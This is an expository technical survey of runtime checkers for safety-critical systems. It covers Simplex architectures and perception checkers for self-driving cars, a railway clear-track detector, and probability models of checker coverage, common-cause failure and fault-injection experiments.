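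These figures assume a steady speed. If the untrusted controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² until the brakes take hold, 0.6 seconds after the last successful check, the vehicle could reach 21.2 m/s and would need about 57 m to stop instead of 52. Each such allowance makes the system safer, but it also makes the checker brake more often when the untrusted controller would have stopped in time by itself.

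More complicated systems have no simple stopping formula, so engineers look for a function of the system's state that shows which states are recoverable. In the braking example, one such function is *B* = *v*²/(2*a*) − *d*. While the vehicle brakes, *v*²/(2*a*) and *d* shrink at the same rate, so *B* stays constant. If *B* is zero or less when the brakes take hold, the vehicle cannot still be moving when *d* reaches zero, because *B* would then be positive. Yang, Islam and colleagues use such functions, called barrier certificates, to find recoverable states and derive the switching rule from them.

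### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Let *R* be a set of recoverable states. The checker accepts a command only if every state it could lead to before the next check is in *R*. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over. The theorem is that a system that starts in *R* never leaves it. The proof goes one interval at a time. If the system is in *R* now, an accepted command keeps it there until the next check, and so does the trusted controller. The same argument then applies to the next interval. It makes no use of how the untrusted controller works, but it does need several assumptions:

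- No state in *R* is harmful.
- The trusted controller works correctly and can keep the system in *R*.
- The calculation of *R* uses an accurate or cautious model of the physical system.
- The checker has correct measurements, within known limits of error.
- The checks and the takeover happen on time.
- Faults in the untrusted controller cannot spread to the checker, the trusted controller or the switch between them.

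Computer engineers can do much to control timing and the spread of faults. In the 1995 design, the untrusted program runs in its own area of memory and can communicate with the outside only through the trusted program. The trusted program can also run at a higher priority, so that a runaway calculation cannot use up its processor time. Recovery can have a deadline too. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing methods of designing backup controllers for leaving this deadline out.

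The physical model can be wrong even when all the software is right. If a wet surface halves the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle in the example needs 90 m to stop. If the checker brakes at 52 m, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at nearly 14 m/s. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, extends the architecture to physical failures, which can change a system's behaviour so much that the original design no longer works. The list of harmful states can also be incomplete. A car that stops on a motorway satisfies the braking formula, but another car may hit it from behind.

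For self-driving cars, the hardest assumption to justify is that the distance in the braking formula is known. A car has to work it out from camera images or laser reflections, usually with a neural network. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that standard Simplex designs leave this step outside the trusted controller, so the whole safety argument depends on it. If the network misses a lorry, the checker has no distance to put into the formula.

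### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the checker its own means of finding obstacles. The paper examines four fatal crashes under automated control with public investigation reports. In three, the system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

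A checker that only has to prevent collisions needs to know how close the nearest part of a solid object is and which line on the road the car must not cross. It can ignore most of what driving software extracts from its sensors, such as whether an obstacle is a pedestrian or a lamp post, or what is hidden behind it. Bansal and colleagues use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, and an existing geometric algorithm. The algorithm takes the points in each vertical column of the scan, starting from the ground, and calculates the slope from one to the next. A change in slope of more than 10 degrees marks an obstacle. Because the rule is explicit, they could prove which obstacles it will detect. The minimum height for guaranteed detection increases roughly in proportion to distance.

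This gives a safe speed. If the algorithm is sure to detect an obstacle early enough to leave a stopping distance *D*, and the greatest delay is *L*, solving the braking formula for speed gives

*v*max = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

In the simulation, the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 m high, and the braking rate was 7.5 m/s². The limit was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. The stopping distance at that speed is only 21 m, although the LiDAR had a range of 100 m. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With the same braking rate and delay, the limit would fall to about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog.

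They tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the method to apply. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had not missed any. In 153 cases they blamed a label that was too large or out of place, and in the other 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes. This agrees with the proof, but the researchers were judging their own detector. The same vehicle can appear in many successive frames, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent trials.

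The researchers then simulated 2,400 approaches to a stopped vehicle, at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and starting distances from 10 to 100 m. In a third of the runs, they hid the vehicle from the driving software. At speeds below the limit, these runs ended exactly as they would have if the car had braked fully from the start. Perfect braking is the right comparison because some runs began too close for any checker to prevent a collision. For example, the car needs 15 m to stop from 15 m/s, and some obstacles were only 10 m ahead. Above the limit, the car collided more often than it would have with perfect braking. False alarms sometimes prevented a collision by slowing the car before it reached the real obstacle.

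The delay assumed in the guarantee looks too short. The limit of 17.7 m/s assumes a delay of at most 10 milliseconds, but the researchers measured up to 38 milliseconds for detection and up to 10 for the decision to brake. Allowing 48 milliseconds lowers the limit to about 17.4 m/s. The measurements also exclude the wait for the next LiDAR scan. If that wait can add 100 milliseconds, the limit falls to about 16.7 m/s.

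The guarantee is also limited to obstacles that are stationary or moving away and that the driving software has missed. If the software has detected a deer and drives into it anyway, the checker does not brake. Hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, and the checker cannot compare the two.

### Letting the checker use machine-learning outputs

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a parked car that the vehicle would have passed safely. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such interventions by passing information both ways between the checker and the machine-learning system.

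In one design, the checker returns the violated constraint to the driving software and requests another proposed action. It brakes only if the second proposal also fails. Every action the car takes provably satisfies the safety constraints, because it has either passed the check or is the trusted fallback, braking. For this protection to last, the constraints must also require the next state to be recoverable, because an action could avoid a collision now and still leave the car going too fast to stop a moment later.

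In the other direction, the checker uses the machine-learning system's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. Bansal and colleagues say that safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit a checker from using such unverified outputs, so they set out conditions under which they consider doing so safe.

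A diagram of the driving software has an arrow wherever a fault in one function can cause a fault in another. The checker may not use anything upstream of the obstacle detector, such as a shared processing step, because one fault there could cause errors in both. It also may not use outputs downstream of the detector, since these would create a loop that the analysis does not cover. The checker can use lane detection because no path of arrows connects it with obstacle detection in either direction. As long as the detected lanes are correct, a missed obstacle still cannot cause a collision within the limits of Perception Simplex.

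If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane fault directly leads to an unsafe action, *f*₂ the probability that the missed obstacle leads to one when nothing stops it, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault makes the checker give a wrong result. The table gives the risk for each design, with an example where *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.5.

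| Design | Probability of an unsafe action when both functions fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.56 |

Bansal and colleagues call the increase in risk over Perception Simplex marginal, but in this example the risk nearly triples. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe, much like a car with faulty brakes, and that neither design covered that case. This is true of the formal guarantee, but in practice Perception Simplex would still brake for a lorry straight ahead, whereas the new checker might place it in the next lane and only release the throttle.

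According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), information from the untrusted part is harmless if it can only narrow the set of actions that the checker would allow anyway. It can invalidate the guarantee if it causes a check to be skipped, for instance because the untrusted part reports high confidence. Lane information that cancels emergency braking causes such a skip, so safety depends on that information being correct.

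It therefore matters how often both functions fail together, which the diagram does not show. Two functions with no arrow between them can still fail for the same reason. In the simulated car, the lane estimates and the obstacle detections came from one model with the same camera and LiDAR inputs, so glare or an unfamiliar road could affect both. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives shared input data as an example of how a sensor and its checker can suffer a common-cause failure.

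The researchers tested three versions of the car in simulation, ten times each in two situations. They made the driving software miss a stationary obstacle, which was either in the car's lane or in the next one.

| Version | Runs with a collision, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
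| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information clearly reduced needless stops. But the tests were in clear daylight without other traffic, and the researchers assumed that lane detection was correct, so they did not test incorrect lane detection, the case in which the two designs differ in safety. They tested the second proposal in another simulator because the first car's driving software could not accept constraints. In that simulator, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs.

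### A railway study of clear-track detection

A proposal about a railway track is easier to check because the track has a known shape. CLEARSY, the French safety engineering firm, studied this for the International Union of Railways (UIC), and Henon (2025) presented the results on the UIC's behalf in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*. The method follows a suggestion by Jackson and colleagues that a machine-learning system should supply results in a form that a simple program can verify.

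A neural network receives an image from a camera at the front of the train and marks the path of any clear track. A conventional controller takes the image from a second camera and looks for the edges of rails, but only along the lines the network marked. It also tests whether the lines could be two parallel rails 1,435 mm apart, with a plausible curve and slope. If the lines pass, it calculates the distance to the end of the path; otherwise it reports a distance of zero.

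For safety, the reported distance must always be shorter than the track that is really clear. Henon divides this requirement into smaller claims, none of which relies on the network. The geometric formulas must be right, the program must implement them correctly, and the computer must execute the program correctly. Formal proof and a vital computer can support those claims. The remaining claim is about the world, namely that a path which passes the checks is really clear. Henon justifies it by arguing that nothing except a clear track can look like two parallel lines at that spacing in front of the train.

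Simple geometry casts doubt on this. Suppose a person half a metre wide stands midway between the rails, 50 m in front of a central camera. Each rail is about 0.72 m from the centre line, but the person extends only 0.25 m to either side. The person therefore hides the rails only beyond about 143 m, nearly 2.9 times as far from the camera as the person is. Up to that point, both rails are visible and correctly spaced. To detect the person, the controller would also have to examine the space between the rails, a check that Henon does not list. A neighbouring track could also cause trouble because its rails are the same distance apart. Henon mentions that multiple tracks need further treatment.

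CLEARSY trained the network on 650 images from a train simulation game and reached about 90% accuracy. Henon calls the training set small and unbalanced, and describes the system as a proof of concept. The cameras had no zoom, so accuracy at a distance was poor. Henon gives no figures for how often the controller accepted a blocked track or rejected a clear one. The study therefore shows how engineers might structure a safety argument, but does not measure how safe the system is.

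CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) concludes more confidently that the proof of concept demonstrates the "relevance and reliability" of the approach. The firm sells safety systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. CLEARSY (2026) also announced a clear-track detection system for ECOTRAIN, a light rail shuttle.

### Is checking easier than doing?

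All these designs depend on checking an output being easier than producing it. This is obviously true for a speed limit, since the checker only has to compare two numbers, however complicated the reasons for choosing the speed. It is also true of the rails to some extent, because the checker needs only geometry to test two given lines, even though finding a track in an image may take a neural network.

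A checker can verify two marked rails more easily than the absence of a pedestrian. The marked rails show the checker where to look, but to confirm that there is no pedestrian, it has to search the whole scene itself, which is the task that nobody could verify in the first place. The rail project safe.trAIn (2025) assumes that, with current technology, only machine learning can detect obstacles in a natural environment. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) concludes more generally that a checker that has to make decisions under uncertainty may be at least as hard to assure as the function it checks.

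*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) shows that a checker that must never accept an unsafe action can accept an action only if it is safe in every situation consistent with the checker's observations. This is because the checker has to make the same decision in any two situations that look the same to it. For example, if its image of a dark road is the same whether or not a pedestrian is there, it must reject any action that would endanger a pedestrian, even when the road is empty and the rejection is a false alarm. To avoid that false alarm and keep the guarantee, the checker needs an observation that distinguishes the two cases, because no decision rule can tell them apart from identical images.

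Jackson and colleagues concluded that a checker with its own simplified perception cannot at once be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. Verification takes a lot of work even for modest programs. They cite an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines that required some 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. In their example, a LiDAR checker that brakes when 10% of the laser points are close will stop the car for snowflakes on an empty road, but one that waits for 90% may miss a motorcycle. An algorithm that separates snow from solid objects would solve both problems but would probably make the checker too complex to verify.

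They therefore propose that the main system should supply evidence that the road is clear. It selects LiDAR points that lie beyond the stretch of road it plans to use, and the sensor signs the data so that the main system cannot fabricate them. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The checker only has to confirm that the points are far enough away and close enough together to leave no gap for an obstacle of a given size. The main system can use any algorithm to find beams that passed between the snowflakes, since a bad choice will leave gaps and the checker will reject it. The checker can thus verify point by point that no such obstacle is present, although the result still depends on the sensor.

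Another approach, Perception Simplex, compares the neural network's detections with those of a second algorithm that has a narrower task and is simple enough to analyse. This checker looks for anything solid above a certain height, rather than for pedestrians specifically. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, do something similar for parcel delivery vehicles. Their checker uses the speed and steering angle to calculate a zone around the vehicle based on its braking path, and a LiDAR detector checks that zone for obstacles. They tried the system on a model car and on a full-size vehicle on a test track.

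A detector with a narrower task can miss some hazards. LiDAR beams spread apart with distance, so a narrow object can fall between them. The Waymo sensor's beams were 0.136 degrees apart, which is about 12 cm at 50 m. In the simulation of Perception Simplex they were 1 degree apart, or about 87 cm at that distance, so a person could stand between two of them. A detector that only finds solid objects also cannot predict that a pedestrian on the pavement is about to step into the road.

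If the checker treated every object near the road as one that might move, it would often intervene needlessly. From 20 m/s, the vehicle in the braking example takes 4.5 seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers almost 7 m in that time, so the checker would have to brake for nearly everyone on the pavement of an ordinary street. In the system of Aniculaesei and colleagues, a false alarm can also end the journey, because only a human safety driver can release the brake after an emergency stop.

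Designers can reduce false alarms by filtering out doubtful detections, but filters are harder to verify. The proof for Perception Simplex covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that remove false detections. Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, avoids most needless interventions by waiting until a collision is imminent. Jackson and colleagues point out that it may then brake too late to prevent the collision. A learned checker might recognise pedestrians better than any of these designs, but engineers would have to estimate its coverage by experiment.

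## Probability models: how much a checker reduces the risk

Once engineers have a figure for a checker's coverage, one multiplication gives the rate of failures that get past it. If a component fails dangerously λ times an hour and its checker catches a share *c* of those failures, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is

λ(1 − *c*).

Schneider Electric's glossary entry *diagnostic coverage* gives this formula along with the definition from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. If a part has 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, 90% coverage leaves 10⁻⁶, which is in the SIL 1 band on the railway scale, and 99% coverage leaves 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 band. Reaching SIL 4 would take more than 99.9% coverage.

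The formula ignores failures that the checker detects. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Calculation of PFH*, justify this for a single channel by assuming that every detected failure stops the equipment. They add that this may work for sensors and computers but not always for the parts that act on the equipment, such as valves.

### Slow repairs and dead checkers

Suppose the equipment keeps running while it waits for a repair. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, the repair takes 24 hours and a demand (an occasion that calls for the safety function) arises once a week on average, so the chance of a demand before the repair is about 14%. With 10⁻⁵ failures an hour and 99% coverage, detected failures would cause about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ missed demands an hour, 14 times as many as the undetected ones. If the checker stopped the equipment within a second, detected failures would cause only about 2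 × 10⁻¹¹ missed demands an hour. In this case, a faster reaction reduces missed demands far more than higher coverage would.

The checker may also fail before the component does. NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derives how long a hidden failure lasts. A failure is about equally likely at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. A checker that fails μ times an hour, with a test every *T* hours, is therefore dead for about μ*T*/2 of the time. The rate of undetected failures becomes

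λ(1 − *c* + *c*μ*T*/2).

If a checker fails as often as the component it monitors and is tested once a year, it will be out of action about 4% of the time. This raises the rate of undetected failures from 10⁻⁷ to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Monthly tests would reduce the rate to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, while improving coverage from 99% to 100% with yearly tests would reduce it only to about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

These figures assume that each test finds every hidden fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls that assumption overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test may be impractical or dangerous. If the annual test found 90% of the checker's faults and the rest remained until the checker was replaced after ten years, the checker would be broken about 8% of the time. VPI largely avoids this problem because its relay opens when fresh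 checkwords stop arriving.

Hidden faults do even more harm in a pair of self-checking channels where one should keep working when the other stops. If the first channel has failed unnoticed and the second then detects its own failure and drops out, the system is left relying on the failed first channel. For two channels like the component above, with annual tests and 24-hour repairs and with common-cause failures left out, the formula in Rausand and Lundteigen gives about 9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, nearly all from this sequence. The IEC 61508 formula gives only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, because it assumes that the system goes to its safe state if the last failure is a detected one. Rausand and Lundteigen consider this questionable because nobody can tell that the second failure is the last while the first is hidden.

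Engineers can analyze such sequences with Markov models, which calculate how long a system spends in each combination of working and failed parts. The ISO report presented in iTeh's *Safety of machinery* applies these models to machine controls, with coverage as a parameter.

NTNU models common-cause failures with a factor β, the share of a part's failures that affect all the redundant parts at once. Such failures also limit a checker's coverage. If 2% of a component's dangerous failures also disable its checker, for instance through a shared power supply, coverage cannot exceed 98%.

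### Why average accuracy is misleading

The chance that a wrong output gets out is

P(component wrong) × P(checker misses, given that the component is wrong).

The second factor is one minus the coverage, and the checker's average error rate cannot replace it. Suppose a component produces 1,000 wrong outputs in a million. A checker that approves everything will classify 99.9% of the outputs correctly, but its coverage is zero because it catches none of the wrong ones.

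Suppose 1,000 of a million outputs are wrong, and a checker catches some of them but makes 1,000 wrong judgements overall. If those judgements are scattered at random, about one wrong output gets through, and coverage is about 99.9%. If half of them fall on wrong outputs, 500 get through and coverage is 50%, although the checker's accuracy is the same.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Errors do tend to fall in the same places. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, explained why this happens even when two programming teams never communicate. They imagined a large population of programs, or versions, written to one specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of versions that fail on it, which later authors call its difficulty. Two versions picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)².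 Averaging over all the inputs in use, written E, gives

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term, E[θ]², is the probability of joint failure that independence predicts. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise, so in any realistic task, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts.

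Suppose two versions each fail with probability 0.1 on the same 1% of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 demands on average. Both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000 demands, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. When the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard 1%, so the second version fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. Used as a checker, the second version therefore gives the right answer in only 90% of the cases where the first fails. Coverage may be somewhat higher than 90%, because a comparator would also reject two wrong answers that differ.

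Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting. In one example, about 99% of inputs made no version fail, and the hardest inputs made 10% of versions fail. A vote among five versions reduced the failure probability by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if versions failed independently. Getting the probability below 10⁻⁹ took 17 versions instead of five. On an input that makes more than half of all possible versions fail, adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail. The numbers were illustrative, since hardly any data existed at the time, but Knight and Leveson soon ran an experiment and rejected independence for real programs.

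Unrelated mistakes in two programs can also cause failures on the same inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, traced one way this happens in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. If an output is true whenever any one of several conditions is true, a mistake in one condition has no visible effect unless all the others are false. If the others are all false on only one input in 100, both programs can fail only on those inputs. Even if the internal mistakes are independent, the programs will fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

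### Deliberately different methods

Two teams may have trouble with different inputs if they work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for every input. The probability that both versions fail is now

E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and then the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the earlier example, suppose each method still has trouble with 1% of inputs, but not necessarily the same 1%.

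| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
| All | once in 10,000 |
| Half | once in 20,000 |
| One in 100 | once in a million, as under independence |
| None | never |

This is a reason to make a checker as different from the component as possible, for instance by using a geometric LiDAR check alongside a neural network that uses camera images. But the table also shows that a small overlap in their failures is enough to lose the benefit, and fog is hard for both cameras and LiDAR.

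Bishop found some pairs of faults in the reactor programs that never caused failures together. When one program was wrong, it always output 1, and when the other was wrong, it always output 0, so they could not both be wrong about the same input. Designers cannot count on this. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. They also warn that a very different method may produce so many more errors that the pair is worse than two versions made by the better method. Both models describe averages over programs that teams might have written, so a particular pair can be much better or worse.

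Joint failures are easier to bound when one channel contains no software. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives a cautious bound from the software channel's overall failure probability and the variation in difficulty for the hardware channel, which engineers can probably estimate. In the worst case, the software fails on exactly the demands where the hardware is most likely to fail. If the software fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and the hardware fails 1% of the time on its worst thousandth of demands, both will fail together on at most 1 in 100,000 demands.

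### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the covariance by using a different measure for the second channel. Their example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hardwired and much simpler. Nobody could credibly claim that the software had no faults, so its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The hardwired channel, however, might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it might never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it ran.

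Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. If the simple channel is perfect, the system does not fail. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most

*p*A × *p*B.

The probabilities can be multiplied here because whether the simple channel is imperfect depends on how it was built and does not vary from one demand to the next. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a failure of the first version suggests that the input is hard, which makes the second version more likely to fail too. But a hard input does not make the simple channel more likely to contain a fault. If it does contain one, the bound already assumes complete dependence between the failures.

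However, the simple channel improves the bound only if there is a chance that it is perfect. A simple channel with one known fault that shows up once in a million demands has *p*B = 1, so the bound is no better than for the complex channel alone. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, later relaxed this requirement by considering a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is so small that it makes no practical difference.

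Assessors do not know *p*A and *p*B and have to estimate them, and doubt about one can spread to the other. If the complex channel fails a test, for example, they may suspect that its builders misunderstood the requirements, which also apply to the simple channel. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared doubts in a third probability, *C*, and assume that the system is certain to fail if the doubts are justified. With *P*A and *P*B as the assessors' estimates for the two channels, the bound is approximately

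*C* + *P*A × *P*B.

With *C* = 10⁻⁵, *P*A = 10⁻³ and *P*B = 10⁻², this gives 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand.

The three judgements need different evidence. Random testing under realistic conditions can support values of *P*A down to about 10⁻⁴. For *P*B, assessors consider how simple the channel is, how thoroughly its builders have analysed it and whether they have a formal proof. Even with a proof, the channel may be imperfect because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby think values of *P*B from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ are credible but acknowledge that nobody has experience estimating it. A single failure of the channel during the final assessment would disprove the claim that it is perfect.

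*C* limits what assessors can claim. British assessors commonly refuse to accept any figure below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system, however good the evidence. If *P*A and *P*B are both 10⁻⁴, their product is 10⁻⁸, but with *C* at 10⁻⁵ the total is still just over 10⁻⁵, so better channels would make almost no difference. Another approach, from Littlewood and Povyakalo, needs no assumption about how the doubts about the two channels are related. If assessors are 95% confident that *p*A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*B is, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to at most 15%.

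For a component with a checker, the rate of uncaught failures is at most the component's failure rate times the probability that the checker is imperfect, plus an allowance for failures in parts the two share, such as sensors. If the component fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour and the probability is 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁸ an hour before the allowance. It doesn't cover false alarms, which need a separate estimate.

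"Perfect" here means only that the checker applies its rule without fault. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the rule itself may match the real danger better in some situations than in others, so assessors have to judge its reliability instead. The problem of dependence then returns, because the rule may fail on the same inputs as the component being checked. CLEARSY's clear-track checker, for example, could do its geometry correctly and still accept a track with a person between the rails, perhaps in the same images that mislead the neural network.

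### Neural networks and what engineers can measure

A neural network can serve as the complex channel in this argument, but it is a poor candidate for the possibly perfect one. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) think a perfect network is unlikely to exist for any real application, because failures are too easy to find. They propose a runtime checker built from examples. It groups examples that have similar internal features in the network, encloses each group in a "box", and marks the box as good or bad depending on how the network performed there. The checker accepts new inputs that fall in good boxes and rejects those in bad ones.

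Bensalem and colleagues outline two statistical guarantees. One limits the error rate inside each box, at a stated level of confidence. The other concerns how often future inputs will fall within boxes that the checker can judge. They leave combining the two to future work, so they do not derive an overall limit on the rate of wrong outputs.

The first guarantee alone needs a lot of data. With Hoeffding's inequality, one of the suggested methods, 1,000 examples without an error give 99% confidence that the error rate in a box is below about 5%. Getting below 0.1% takes 2.3 million examples, or about 4,600 with a sharper formula for zero errors. Each box needs its own examples. If there are 100 boxes and each bound has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 100%, so each box would need a much higher confidence level.

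The examples must also come from the same mix of conditions as the inputs in service. Suppose a network is wrong on 20% of foggy images and 0.1% of clear ones, and its checker misses half of the errors on foggy images and 1% of the errors on clear images. If 1% of images are foggy, coverage is about 66%. If 10% are foggy, coverage drops to about 52%, and about ten times as many wrong outputs get past the checker.

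For random hardware faults, engineers can estimate failure rates from records, choose the test interval and measure coverage by injecting faults. For design faults, they can collect a component's errors and count how many its checker misses. Counting misses gets harder as the component and checker improve, because misses become rarer. If the component is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and the checker misses 1% of the errors, there will be one miss in 100,000 outputs on average, and testers need a reliable way to recognise it.

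Measuring difficulty takes many programs for the same task. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen report such a measurement in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, but the builders of a real system usually have only one or two versions. Difficulty is easier to measure for neural networks, because developers can train many copies from different random starting points and count how many fail on each image. The result applies only to that training method and is little guide to a checker of another kind. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure, not assume, how far two versions fail together. No such measurement exists for *P*B or *C*. A channel either has a fault or does not, and these figures are only measures of how strongly the assessors doubt it.

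## Experiments on computers and programs: injected faults and hand-written checks

Hardware faults are too rare for engineers to measure a checker's coverage by waiting for them. If a chip fails once in ten years, a laboratory with 100 chips will see about ten failures a year, and it takes roughly a thousand failures to tell 99% coverage from 99.9%. Researchers therefore cause faults deliberately, a method called fault injection.

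Researchers can produce real faults by bombarding a chip with radiation or exposing it to electromagnetic interference, but they cannot choose exactly where a fault occurs or reproduce it. With a debugger, a simulated circuit or a computer emulated in software, they can flip a chosen bit at a chosen step of a program, as often as they like. They run the program without a fault, then run it again with one and compare the outputs.

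Many injected faults do not affect the result, and counting them as successes overstates coverage. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Software-based Soft-Error Mitigation Using AN-Codes*, Hoffmann, Ulbrich and colleagues flipped single bits in the instructions of a small program that takes a majority vote among three numbers. Of 2,152 flips, 784 had no influence on the result. The processor or the operating system detected another 918, for instance because the program tried to use memory that did not belong to it. The remaining 450 gave a wrong result without any warning. Coverage concerns only faults that cause an error, so it was 67%; including the harmless flips would raise it to 79%. The program had no checker of its own, so the 67% reflects protection that ordinary computers already provide.

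### Two processors on one chip

Kottke and Steininger (2004), in *A Generic Dual Core Architecture with Error Containment*, tested a fail-silent processor for cars that has two identical cores on one chip. The first core controls the memory and other devices. The second runs the same program one and a half clock cycles later, and self-checking comparators compare the two cores' outputs. The cores share a power supply, so a voltage spike can hit both at once. Because of the delay, it hits them at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same error in both.

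In a gate-level version of the design, the researchers held each gate input at 0 and then at 1, one fault at a time, while the cores ran a test program. A fault-free copy of the whole design ran alongside for comparison.

| | First design | With delayed writes |
|---|---|---|
| Faults injected | 114,662 | 117,410 |
| Faults that the test program activated | 106,399 | 107,792 |
| Activated faults never detected | 0 | 0 |
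| Faults detected only after a wrong write | 15,619 | 0 |

The first design detected every activated fault within one and a half clock cycles. But in about one case in seven, the first core had already made an incorrect write to memory or another device. Kottke and Steininger therefore added a unit that delays each write for two cycles, until the comparators have finished. If the comparators find a mismatch, the unit turns the write into a harmless read. In 320 cases the error appeared only during the write, so the memory must also reject data with a wrong parity bit, an extra bit that reveals when a single bit has flipped.

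The new delay unit slightly reduced availability as well as speed. In the first design, a fault in the second core never affected the output, because that core only checks. With the delay unit, 98 such faults altered the processor's output, because the unit blocked correct writes from the first core.

The result is strong evidence about single permanent faults, but weaker evidence about the 8% of faults that the test program never activated. Kottke and Steininger plausibly assume that the comparators and parity checks would also detect those in the shared circuits, but a fault that stays hidden can still combine with a later one. The researchers also injected no voltage spikes, although these were the reason for running the cores at different times.

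For some common-cause failures they relied on analysis instead. If the clock signal stops reaching both the second core and the circuits that delay the first core's outputs for comparison, the comparator receives two frozen values, which probably match, and the first core keeps running unchecked. To prevent this, the design routes the clock to the second core and then to the first, which must regularly reset an independent timer. If the shared part of the clock line breaks, the first core stops too, and the timer runs out.

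### Coded arithmetic in whole programs

Schiffel tested whether coded arithmetic detects errors in whole programs as well as the theory predicts. Her six programs included an antilock brake, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a general-purpose controller. She injected the effects that a hardware fault can have on a program: a wrong operand, a wrong operation, a wrong result or a value that never reaches memory.

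For comparison, she tested SWIFT, in which the compiler makes the program do most calculations twice on the same processor and stop if the two results differ. The table gives the share of runs that ended in an undetected wrong output for two of the programs.

| Protection | Antilock brake, one error per run | Controller, permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 65.1% |
| Duplicated calculations (SWIFT) | 8.3% | 14.7% |
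| Multiples of *A* only | 6.9% | 0% |
| With signatures | 0.34% | 0% |
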